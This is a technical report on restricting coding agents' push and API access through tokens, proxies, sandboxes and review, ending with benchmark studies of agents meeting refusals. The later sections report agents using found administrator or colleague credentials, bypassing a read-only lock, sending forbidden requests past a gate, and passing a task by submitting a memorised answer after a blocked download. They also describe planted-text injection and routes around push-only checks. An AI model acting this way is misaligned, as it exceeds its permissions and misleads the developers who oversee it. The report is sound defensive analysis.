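*Authenticate with forges*, a guide to running Claude in a sandbox, keeps the token inside the sandbox and warns that a compromised session can reach it. It therefore advises using a token that covers a single repository, expires in 7 to 30 days, and lacks the "workflow" scope unless the agent needs it. Without that scope, GitHub normally rejects a push that changes an automated-build file (action 7). Omitting the scope costs nothing and also works for public repositories, where push rulesets are not available.

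An agent that only reviews code or answers questions can use a deploy key, which is an SSH key attached to one repository. The key only allows fetching unless an administrator gives it write access.

Agents that run as a service often use a GitHub App, which has its own permissions. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes two kinds of token the app can use. With a user access token, the app acts for the developer and can do only what both the developer's and the app's permissions allow. An installation access token lets the app act on its own behalf, but only in the repositories the installation covers, and it expires after an hour.

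The installation token's permissions don't depend on the developer's own, so someone who can only read a repository might get an agent to change it. GitHub prevents this for Copilot's cloud agent by letting only people with write access start it, and by never showing it comments from anyone else.

The permissions on an app's token can also differ from one agent to the next. In an example from Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, an agent that rewrites pull request descriptions gets a token that can't push code.

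| Credential | Acts as | Covers | Can push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token with "repo" scope | The developer | Every repository the developer can use | Wherever the developer can |
| Fine-grained personal token | The developer | Chosen repositories | With write access to contents |
| Read-only deploy key | No user | One repository | No |
| App's user access token | The developer, through the app | Repositories open to both | If both the developer and the app can |
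| App's installation access token | The app | Repositories in the installation | If the app can |

None of these credentials can limit pushes to one branch. Write access to a repository's contents covers both feature branches and main, so the limit has to come from a server rule or a proxy that inspects each push.

### Fetching and pushing over HTTPS

When git uses HTTPS, a fetch and a push each begin with a request for the server's list of refs, followed by a request that does the work. For the "acme/shop" repository, the protocol documentation from Git gives these requests:

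| Operation | Request for the list of refs | Request that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Clone or fetch | GET `/acme/shop.git/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack` | POST `/acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack` |
| Push | GET `/acme/shop.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` | POST `/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack` |

The service names describe the server's side, so the server "uploads" when the agent fetches and "receives" when the agent pushes.

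Fetching and pushing over HTTP both use POST, so a rule that allows only GET doesn't give the agent read-only access. The agent could see the names of the branches but couldn't clone the repository or fetch from it. An older version of the protocol fetches files with GET alone, but the large code hosts use the newer one. A rule on the path works better because it can allow fetches (`git-upload-pack`) and refuse pushes (`git-receive-pack`).

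The URL path contains the repository and the direction of transfer, but the branch names are in the body of the POST request, in the list of ref changes that a push sends before its packed commits. A proxy that limits branches therefore has to read the start of the body, and one that looks for keys must also unpack the commits. To recognise an overwrite of main (action 5), a proxy also needs enough of the repository's history to trace the new commit's ancestors.

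### OpenShell's rule for one repository

NVIDIA uses path rules to let an agent push to a single repository. For "acme/shop", the relevant part of the policy would be:

```yaml
push_to_one_repository:
  binaries:
    - { path: /usr/bin/git }
  endpoints:
    - host: github.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      rules:
        - allow: { method: GET,  path: "/acme/shop.git/info/refs*" }
        - allow: { method: POST, path: "/acme/shop.git/git-upload-pack" }
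        - allow: { method: POST, path: "/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack" }
      enforcement: enforce
```

Deleting the `git-receive-pack` line makes the access read-only. With the line in place, git can push to any branch of the repository, so the entry blocks pushes to an outsider's repository but doesn't stop git from overwriting main. The entry also matches the path exactly, so requests from a clone whose saved address lacks the ".git" ending would be refused, which is inconvenient but safe.

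The policy's unrestricted entry for Python's package tools covers github.com as well as the API, so a Python program that makes its own git requests could apparently push to any repository its token allows. A team that adopts the policy should remove that host or restrict its paths.

The policy also opens GitHub's API for the repository. Its GraphQL rules explicitly block requests to delete a branch or edit its protection, while the tutorial's April 2026 version had no such rules. But both versions allow every method on the repository's paths in the REST API, which offers equivalent operations. An agent whose token has enough permissions could therefore delete a branch or weaken its protection without using git. Most agents need only a few REST operations, such as opening a pull request, so the policy should allow only those.

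### SSH connections

Git can also connect over SSH, which has its own encryption and doesn't use HTTP. The repository and service names are sent inside the encrypted connection, so a proxy that terminates TLS can't read them or apply path rules. On GitHub, a developer's SSH key also normally works for every repository the developer can push to.

I recommend blocking SSH from the sandbox and using HTTPS for all git traffic. Blocking SSH's usual port is not enough, because GitHub also accepts SSH on the HTTPS port under a separate host name, which should stay off the allowlist. Git has a setting that rewrites SSH addresses as HTTPS ones, so existing projects can keep working.

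A team that must keep SSH needs a proxy that accepts the SSH connection itself, identifies the user, reads the git request, and opens its own connection to the host.

### Claude Code's cloud proxy

Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the developer's credential away from the agent. A push goes through these steps:

1. Before the session, the developer connects a GitHub account, and Anthropic keeps the credential encrypted on its own servers.
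2. The session starts in a new virtual machine, where git has only a limited credential meant for the proxy.
3. Git sends the push to the proxy, which verifies the limited credential.
4. The proxy inspects the push and refuses to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag.
5. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the real token and forwards the push to GitHub, which applies its own rules.

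Anthropic used to make a stricter check at the fourth step. Its October 2025 announcement of cloud sessions described a proxy that made sure a push went only to the configured branch, and its documentation still said in July 2026 that pushes worked only for the session's current working branch. Anthropic's newer *cloud environments* documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and tells teams to use GitHub's branch rules for that.

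A team that relied on the old check and had no ruleset for main therefore lost its protection against action 5 without changing anything. Vendors can change a hosted control at any time, so a team should have its own ruleset on main even if the vendor promises a branch limit. The team can also test the limit regularly by having a session push to a scratch branch that the limit should block.

The proxy is stricter with GitHub's API. It serves requests only for repositories that the developer has attached to the session, and answers others with a 403 error. It refuses all GraphQL requests, whatever token they contain. This blocks the pull request and issue commands of GitHub's command-line program, but the REST API can perform most of the same actions. Refusing GraphQL also avoids a problem with OpenShell, whose GraphQL rules can't be limited to one repository.

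A user can undo part of this protection by setting a GitHub token as an environment variable. Normally the variable contains only a placeholder, and the proxy supplies the real credential. A token set by the user is passed unchanged into the virtual machine, where any command Claude runs can read it. For other services, Anthropic has added a store of "network secrets" that a proxy attaches outside the machine, so users no longer need to put those keys in environment variables.

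All this applies to environments that Anthropic hosts. A company that runs cloud sessions on its own machines supplies its own git credentials unless it opts in to the same proxy.

### Holding a push for approval

GitProxy, from the financial industry's open-source foundation FINOS, can hold a push until a person reviews it. Banks use it when their developers contribute to public projects, and FINOS names Citi, RBC and NatWest among its users. An agent's push raises the same concern as a bank employee's, that private code or a key might leave the company, although GitProxy wasn't designed for coding agents.

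According to FINOS's *Processors*, GitProxy first establishes who is pushing. It sends the token to the code host to identify the account, then looks up that account in its own list of users. It ignores the author's name in the commits because the client supplies it, so an agent could enter anyone's name and easily fool a system that decides permissions by author. GitProxy caches a successful lookup for seven days, so a revoked token could still pass this step during that time, although the code host would reject the push.

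GitProxy then checks that the repository is on its approved list and that this user may push to it. Each push may update only one branch or tag. GitProxy clones the repository, adds the new commits to its copy, looks for commits hidden in the packed data, and searches the changes for forbidden patterns. It can also run Gitleaks, a scanner for keys and passwords, but this is off by default, so a team that wants to stop action 6 has to turn it on.

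If the checks pass, GitProxy holds the push and returns a link for a reviewer. FINOS's *GitProxy User Manual* explains that after approval, the developer must push the same commits again before GitProxy forwards them. The approval applies to particular commit IDs, so an agent can't get harmless code approved and then push something else. Reviewers log in separately from git, so an agent can't approve its own work with its push token alone.

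The wait is inconvenient for an agent that works unattended. GitProxy doesn't email reviewers, so the agent or its user has to send a reviewer the link, and someone has to trigger the second push. An administrator can install a script that approves routine pushes automatically and rejects others or sends them to a reviewer. It could, for example, approve small documentation changes and hold everything else. The other checks still run, and an approved push still has to be sent twice.

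With GitProxy, the agent holds its own GitHub token and sends it through the proxy. FINOS asks for a classic token with the "repo" scope. The same token works if the agent connects to GitHub directly, so GitProxy controls an agent only if a firewall blocks every other route to the code host.

### Copilot's cloud agent

GitHub runs both Copilot's cloud agent and the server that receives its work, so it can enforce a one-branch limit without a separate proxy. For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name starts with "copilot/" and lets the agent push only there. If someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. The agent can't run `git push` or other git commands directly, and its credentials allow only simple pushes. The repository's branch rules also apply.

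The agent opens its pull request as a draft, which only a person can mark as ready for review. GitHub doesn't let the person who requested the work approve it. The same rule covers automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. GitHub attributes their work to the automation's creator, who can't approve it even though nobody asked for that particular change.

GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the developer as co-author, and the commit message links to the session log. Copilot also signs its commits, so a reviewer can confirm that the agent made them and that nobody has altered them since. By contrast, an agent running on a laptop with the developer's token can make commits that look exactly like the developer's.

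### Separating the agent from the writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents as automated jobs on GitHub, give the agent no credential that can write. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent job with read-only permissions and separate jobs that make any changes after the agent finishes. To open a pull request, the agent calls an MCP tool that records the request, and its changes go into a patch file.

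In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), fixed filters check the agent's recorded requests after it exits. They confirm that the workflow's author allowed each type of operation, enforce a limit such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. A second AI agent, which also has no write access, then examines the requests and the patch for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops. Otherwise, a new job receives only the permissions it needs. For example, the job that creates an issue can write issues but can't change code.

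This design makes a tool gateway much more effective. The agent can still run git in its shell, but it has no credential to push with. The MCP tool is therefore its only intended way to write to GitHub, and all requests made through that tool pass through the filters. Son needed an experimental operating system to force tool calls through a gateway, whereas GitHub gets a similar result for writes by withholding the credential.

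The drawback is that the agent can't respond to what happens after a write. For example, it can't push a branch, see GitHub's automated build fail, and fix the problem in the same run. A run may also finish only partly, because GitHub doesn't undo earlier changes if a later one fails.

How much a person reviews depends on the settings. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists optional operations that push to an existing pull request's branch, approve a waiting automated build, and, experimentally, merge a pull request under certain conditions. A team that enables the last two could let an agent's code run and reach main without anybody reading it. I would leave both off in any repository where builds have access to secrets. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* also describes settings that restrict which files a patch may change, which can stop an agent from editing automated-build files.

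The AI check is the weakest part of the sequence. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions, so it may well miss the same things. GitHub lets teams supplement this step with ordinary scanners, which don't follow instructions hidden in the patch.

### What each design trusts, and a second token

| Design | Who holds the credential that can push | Main check before the code host accepts the work | What has to hold |
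|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's push rule | The sandbox, or the proxy with credential injection | Repository and service | No looser entry in the policy, and branch rules on the host |
| Claude Code's cloud proxy | Anthropic | No deletions, branches only | Anthropic's servers, and branch rules on the host |
| FINOS GitProxy | The agent | Contents of the push, then a reviewer | A careful reviewer, and a firewall around other routes |
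| Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub | One branch | GitHub's own controls, and the person who merges |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A separate job | Type, number and contents of the writes | The containers, and the workflow's settings |

These designs limit only the credential or route that the team intended the agent to use. Suppose an agent working on "acme/shop" finds an administrator's token in an old script and uses it to call the code host's API (action 2). The API can change files and branches without a git push, so the request bypasses a proxy that inspects only pushes.

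OpenShell would block the call if it targeted another repository and no looser entry applied. The sample policy would forward any REST request for "acme/shop", and GitHub would check it against the administrator's rights. Claude Code's proxy also refuses requests for repositories that aren't attached to the session, but Anthropic documents no comparable limit on what a user's own token can do in an attached repository.

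With GitProxy, the token the agent already has also works on GitHub's API, so the agent doesn't need to find a second one. The firewall should therefore block the API as well as direct pushes, or send API traffic through a proxy with its own path rules.

Copilot's one-branch limit applies to Copilot's own credential, and its firewall must allow the hosts the agent uses to work with GitHub. A script that used a different token with those hosts would presumably have that token's rights. In Agentic Workflows, the script's access would depend on whether the workflow's allowlist includes the API. GitHub reduces the chance that the agent will find a token by keeping credentials out of its container and hiding selected parts of the machine's file system. However, the agent can still read a token that someone once committed to the repository, and the reliable remedy is to revoke it.

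## What git rules cannot judge, and what neither layer sees

An agent that pushes to its own feature branch with a credential for one repository can satisfy every git rule and still push wrong or harmful code. Git rules check who pushes, where, and in what form. They can catch a key in a known format, but not a payment function that charges customers twice. Neither the network checkpoint nor the git server can detect harm that happens only on the developer's own machine.

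### Whether review keeps up

Tests and reviewers have to check the content of a change. A test covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and an agent can often edit the tests. Much therefore depends on the reviewers, who now have far more code to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

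The share of pull requests approved without a comment held steady at about half. Such an approval satisfies a required-review rule, but the server cannot check how closely the reviewer read the code, or whether they read it at all.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that it misses defects nobody has found yet. It is even weaker evidence about hostile code, which its author would try to hide. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

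The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. Both results could be right, since they concern different kinds of work. Pull requests from an agent that runs on a laptop under the developer's name probably belong with the second kind.

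A review also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the flaw. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review and were less likely to be merged than their other pull requests, and interpreted this as closer scrutiny. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often missed recurring weaknesses in agents' security patches while rejecting other changes over minor issues.

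The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code cannot scale and provides no real assurance, so agents should inspect it instead. The figures from He and colleagues support the point about scale, but the claim about assurance is stronger than the evidence supports. Text that misleads the agent writing the code may also mislead an AI reviewer.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and tracking which code nobody reads. Some projects already seem to decide what to review by perceived risk. Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports no-review rates of 69% for agents' test changes and 25% for their bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes is risky because a weakened test lets later mistakes through and because automated builds run the test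 code.

### Builds that start before a merge

A path limit can stop an agent from editing an automated-build file (action 7), but the commands in that file usually run other files from the same branch. If the build file runs the tests, the build machine runs whatever tests the agent pushed, with the machine's own network access and any secrets the build receives. The resulting traffic doesn't pass through the agent's egress proxy because it comes from a different machine. Rules that protect main don't help either, because the build can start without a merge. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents started a build from a draft pull request.

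One answer is to hold the build until a person has reviewed the change, as GitHub does by default for its own cloud agent. Teams can do the same for other agents. The approver should read the changed tests and scripts as well as the build file, because the build will run those too. GitHub also relies on this approval to interrupt chains in which one automation's pull request triggers another automation.

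When builds need approval, the agent can't use the results until somebody responds. A team that finds this too slow can instead make unapproved builds less dangerous. Builds of unmerged branches should receive no deployment keys or other valuable secrets, and should run on a fresh machine with its own egress limits. GitHub lets administrators attach secrets to a deployment environment and restrict that environment to chosen branches, so a build from a feature branch can't read the key that a build from main uses to deploy the product.

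### Why a published secret must be replaced

Suppose an agent pushes a key to a public repository (action 6), and a developer removes the commit ten minutes later. This only moves the branch to a history without that commit. The server may keep the commit for some time, and anyone who knows its ID may still be able to open it. Clones and forks made during those ten minutes contain their own copies, which the developer cannot delete. Automated programs also search public repositories for keys, so ten minutes is long enough for a stranger to have found the key.

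The developer therefore has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, create a new one, and check the service's logs for unfamiliar use. Cleaning up the git history can wait, because on a protected main branch an administrator must first lift the rule against force pushes, and the key would remain usable in the meantime.

Agents don't seem to hard-code credentials more often than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found apparent hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. The rate for agents ranged from 0.5% for Codex and Cursor to 3.3% for Claude Code. Even at 0.9%, a company with 1,000 agent pull requests a month would expect about nine with an apparent credential.

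Publishing private source code or customer records is worse than publishing a key, because nobody can revoke them. The only protection is to prevent the push, so an agent that works on private material should have no credential that can write to a public repository.

### Changes on a code host that are not pushes

An agent can also use the code host's API to post comments, publish releases or change settings. Many of these writes involve no new commit, so git rules have nothing to inspect. When a script makes them, the tool gateway doesn't see them either, and other controls have to apply:

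| Write | Possible harm | Do git rules apply? | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an issue or posting a comment | Private text becomes public, or another agent acts on it | No | A token without write access to issues and pull requests; a proxy rule on method and path |
| Editing a file through the API | The same as a push | Yes, branch rules | A proxy rule on method and path |
| Merging a pull request | Unread code reaches main | Yes, required reviews and checks | A proxy rule that refuses merge requests |
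| Publishing a release | Users install faulty or hostile software | Partly, through rules on tags | A proxy rule on the release paths |
| Changing settings | A private repository becomes public, or a branch rule disappears | No | A token without administration rights |

On GitHub, the permission to write a repository's contents covers releases as well as pushes, so a token that can push a feature branch can also publish a release. A release normally refers to a tag, a ref that marks one version of the code, so a ruleset that restricts new tags will block most new releases. It doesn't protect the files attached to an existing release. A proxy rule can refuse writes to both releases and their attached files.

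Comments are harder to control because many agents have a good reason to post them. A path rule can limit an agent to one repository's issues, but it cannot filter comments by content. Deleting a bad comment may not help, since GitHub emails comments to people who follow the discussion.

An issue can also start more work by triggering one of GitHub's automations. By default, these ignore events from users without write access, but an agent that posts with a developer's credential normally has that access. The creator of an automation can also choose which tools it may use. An automation that only labels issues, for example, doesn't need a tool that changes code.

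### Deleted work

Git can restore a committed file, but it usually has no copy of changes that the developer never committed or staged, so deleting them (action 8) can be permanent.

File limits prevent only some of this damage. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the workspace, the folder where the agent does its task. GitLab's sandbox allows writes only to the working directory and the folder for temporary files. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Such limits protect the rest of the disk, but the agent must be able to change the project's files, so it can also erase their contents.

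According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, sandboxed commands can write to the workspace by default but cannot change the `.git` folder, which holds the repository's commits and hooks. A command could therefore delete a developer's uncommitted edits but not existing commits.

The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own clone, so that the developer's unfinished work isn't in the folder the agent can change. If they must share a folder, the developer should commit or take a snapshot before the session starts and keep the copy where the agent cannot write. Regular pushes to a feature branch also back up the agent's own work, if a server rule prevents force pushes and deletions on that branch.

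### Changed files that another program runs later

An agent can also leave behind a changed file that runs after its session has ended. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. A project often has its own copy of Prettier in a folder of installed packages, and an agent could put malicious code into that copy. Git usually ignores this folder, so the change might not appear in its list of modified files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the altered copy runs outside the Codex sandbox.

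OpenAI combines the sandbox with training that makes the model less likely to do this. A team can also have the agent work in its own clone or container, so that the developer's editor never runs packages the agent could change. If the agent and developer share a folder, the sandbox can make the installed packages read-only after installation, and the developer can delete and reinstall them if anything looks wrong.

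Editor settings, git hooks and the harness's own configuration pose a similar problem because they can contain commands. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. It recommends blocking agents from changing such files, even with the user's approval, and having developers make any changes by hand.

Commey (2026, *Names Are Not Objects*) built Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system with detailed rules for these files. The agent runs in a sandbox with no direct access to the project's files or the network. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that works out which file the request would affect, applies the rules to that file, and then carries out the request. One file can have several names, so a rule that checks only the requested name can miss the file it is meant to protect.

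By default, the broker requires a person's approval before it changes shell scripts, GitHub's automated-build files, or the settings of common editors and harnesses. It refuses direct writes to the `.git` folder. Some tools recognise a special folder by the files inside it, so ZTAC's rules protect those files whatever the folder is called. The same rules apply to programs the broker starts for the agent, but these programs cannot request approval, so any change that needs it fails.

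Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, eight of which left a file for another program to run later. All eight succeeded against an allowlist of tools, and still succeeded when Commey added a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. That sandbox permits writes to the workspace, and the harm occurs only when the developer's own programs use the files. None succeeded with ZTAC, which blocked three and held five for a person to decide, so in those five cases the protection depends on the reviewer refusing.

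Across the whole suite, 66 attacks succeeded against the allowlist, 56 against the allowlist with the sandbox, and two against ZTAC. The two that succeeded against ZTAC sent disguised secrets to a permitted destination. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, because Commey wrote both the system and the attacks and tested them on one small Python project on a Mac. The eight cases are still informative, because they follow from what an ordinary sandbox allows.

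ZTAC also requires approval for switching branches, resetting and merging, because these git commands can overwrite local files. But ordinary files in the workspace remain writable, so a script can still delete them. Commey mentions YoloFS, which stages an agent's changes so that the user can inspect and undo them. Staging suits action 8 better because the user doesn't have to predict which command will do the damage.

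ZTAC disrupts some normal work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. The other three failed because they needed to start additional programs, create a separate Python environment, or use a form of commit that ZTAC blocks.

The list of protected files also needs maintenance, since a new tool may run a file that no rule covers. Some files cannot go on the list because a coding agent has to edit them, such as tests and sometimes the Makefile, which contains commands for building the project. Both run when the developer next builds or tests the code, and Commey concedes that someone has to review the change to judge them. Until then, the developer should run the agent's code inside a sandbox too.

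## What enforcement costs, and how agents react to a refusal

ZTAC's failed workflows are a small example of the drawbacks of enforcement. A rule that stops a harmful action usually stops some useful ones too, and the agent then spends time and money looking for another way to finish. The alternative it finds may be fine, such as installing a package from a permitted source, or it may be what the rule was meant to prevent, such as using a colleague's credential.

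### Twelve models under three policies

Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to measure the downsides of enforcement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They paired twelve models with harnesses, and each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

Under the open policy, the agent ran as root, with unrestricted network access and writable files. The middle policy only made the agent an ordinary user. The strictest policy added the proxy with its 205-domain allowlist, made the system directories and most of the home directory read-only, and closed the remaining ways to gain privileges. It lowered success and raised cost for all twelve pairs:

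| Model | Harness | Success, open policy | Success, strictest policy | Loss on the 82 solvable tasks (points) | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 3.2 | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 2.4 | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 63.3% | 9.7 | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 67.8% | 4.0 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 6.1 | 35% |
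| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | 4.1 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 13.5 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 13.0 | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 12.2 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 12.2 | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 10.9 | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 40.4% | 11.8 | 34% |

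Across all 89 tasks, success fell by 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) to 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and cost rose by 16.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 167.3% (Grok 4.5). Grok kept most of its success by spending far more, about $123 per pass through the tasks, up from $46. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little, but a team can't predict these losses from unrestricted scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 tied under the open policy but ended 4.5 points apart under enforcement.

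Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required writing to a directory that the policy made read-only, and the seventh needed a blocked website. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 tasks each have a permitted solution. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and the researchers wrote new ones for the remaining 32.

On these 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents still rarely gave up early (2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%). A team that tightens its policy should therefore expect to need longer time limits and larger budgets.

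Most of the drop in success came from the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked, where the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. This suggests that any team can test a new policy with little effort by running the project's normal installation, build and test commands under it before applying it to an agent. If a command fails, the team can install the missing tool in advance or adjust the rule, so the agent won't have to work around the problem in every session.

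### How much of the loss comes from the network

The strictest policy restricts the network, the files and the agent's privileges together, so the network rule's share of the loss is unknown, though the middle policy narrows it down somewhat. Removing root access alone lowered success on the 82 tasks from 72.5% to 66.9%, which is most of the total drop. The strictest policy's other restrictions, including the allowlist, lowered it by another 1.8 points.

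The added cost may therefore be modest for a team whose agents already run without administrator rights. For nine of the twelve pairs, moving from the middle policy to the strictest raised spending on the 82 tasks by less than 15% or lowered it slightly. Grok 4.5 again had the largest increase, at about 45%.

The network rule alone made only one task impossible. That task required counting the tokens in a dataset, using a file available only from Hugging Face. The benchmark's own solutions for 36 tasks download something, from 30 domains in all. The allowlist contained only nine of those domains, and Davidovich and colleagues added none of the others, but for every other blocked download, an allowed host had an equivalent.

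That result depends on a broad allowlist, which included many package registries and the wildcard entry for Amazon's cloud. A list with a single registry would probably block more tasks. Because the study measured the burden of enforcement and not the protection it provides, its figures can't show whether a stricter policy would justify the added burden.

### Retries and workarounds

Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records met at least one refusal. The refusals were very unevenly distributed:

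| Restriction | Refusals | Runs with at least one | Average in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 392 | 283 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Many of the network refusals, which averaged 10.5, may come from ordinary software retrying requests rather than from an agent trying to get out. About 62% were repeat requests to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run, and package installers retry by default. The records don't show which repeats were automatic and which were deliberate. Errors that looked final, such as "read-only file system", led to no repeats. Because network requests are repeated so often, an alert that counts refusals would go off constantly. Counting the different destinations that an agent tries in a session should be more useful.

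When retrying failed, agents usually built a workaround, which can make a task much more expensive without changing how often the agent succeeds. Davidovich and colleagues studied GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, with 100 runs per task under each of two policies. When the task was compiling a C compiler, success held at 84% but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. When it was training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. In nearly all cases, the extra money went on building tools from source or finding substitute data.

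A few agents answered without doing the work. On the dataset task that the network rule had made impossible, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In one of them, the proxy refused the download and the agent counted nothing. The model may have memorised the number from its training data, and the benchmark checked only whether the number was right. When a refusal blocks a necessary input, a reviewer should check that the agent obtained it some other way.

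### Attempts to cross a boundary

Terminal-Bench tasks give agents little reason to do anything harmful. Dhuri built situations that do. The three agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and they faced four kinds of boundary:

- An approved address refuses the agent's request, and the documentation describes an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's token doesn't work, while a more powerful one lies in an unrelated file and the documentation describes a destructive administrator route.
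- Planted text tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented package for a job that needs no package.

For the first three, Dhuri put a gate in front of a mock service. The gate was a simple filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, and it kept its own log. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps (each a single run). OpenCode made all five attempts, three without a rules file and two with one. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. OpenCode sent seven of them in one run, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file, even though the refusal message identified the gate.

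Without a gate, the same kind of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused it in three of those. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, both behind the gate and without it, but an error in the run script put all of these runs behind the gate. The only runs without the gate used a third file, which contained no checkable rules. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file or the gate changed how often agents tried.

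The samples are also small, with 15 runs for each combination of boundary and file, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict. Dhuri alone wrote the tasks, the rules and the gate, and judged the agents' messages. The perfect blocking rate is weak evidence about gates in general, because the gate's list contained exactly the requests the experiment was designed to provoke, while a company has to write its list without knowing what an agent will try.

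When the address was refused, the agent stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs, although in one of these it had first tried the forbidden route. When the destructive route was available, agents asked a person to decide in 28 of 45 runs, and no agent destroyed data.

The rules file may have reduced one behaviour, the use of tokens the agent had found. Without the file, OpenCode used a found token in all five of its runs in the destructive set. With the file, which prohibited this, it tried once in five runs, and the gate blocked the request. Five runs are too few to prove an effect.

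The file also made Codex CLI do worse in Dhuri's ordinary programming tests, because the agent followed a rule in the file instead of the task. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The rule required an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, for any operation that a caller might retry. Codex added the key where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests didn't send one. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that the rule could have been clearer. Still, written rules have drawbacks as an alternative to enforcement, since a vague one can break working code while leaving the forbidden action possible.

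### Legitimate detours and attempts to defeat the rule

A legitimate detour reaches the goal of the task by means that the rule allows. An attempt to defeat the rule obtains the thing that the rule withholds. The difference is usually clear for the refusals that network and git rules produce:

| Refusal | Legitimate detour | Attempt to defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy blocks an unlisted package host | Installing the same version from a listed registry | Changing the proxy's settings |
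| The server finds a key in a push (action 6) | Removing the key from the unpushed commits | Disguising the key so that the scanner misses it |
| The server refuses to overwrite main (action 5) | Opening a pull request from a new branch | Using an administrator's token to lift the rule |
| The code host rejects the agent's credential | Reporting the problem and asking for access | Using a colleague's credential |

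Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested two cases of this kind. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue each one by playing the user and writing the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got an error that the file was read-only. A judging model looked for any action whose purpose or effect was to make the file writable or to write to it another way. Checking the file's permissions to diagnose the error would not count.

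After Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did. In the other scenario, the service rejected the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Written prohibitions help with some models, but a lock that the agent's own account can remove works only if the model leaves it in place.

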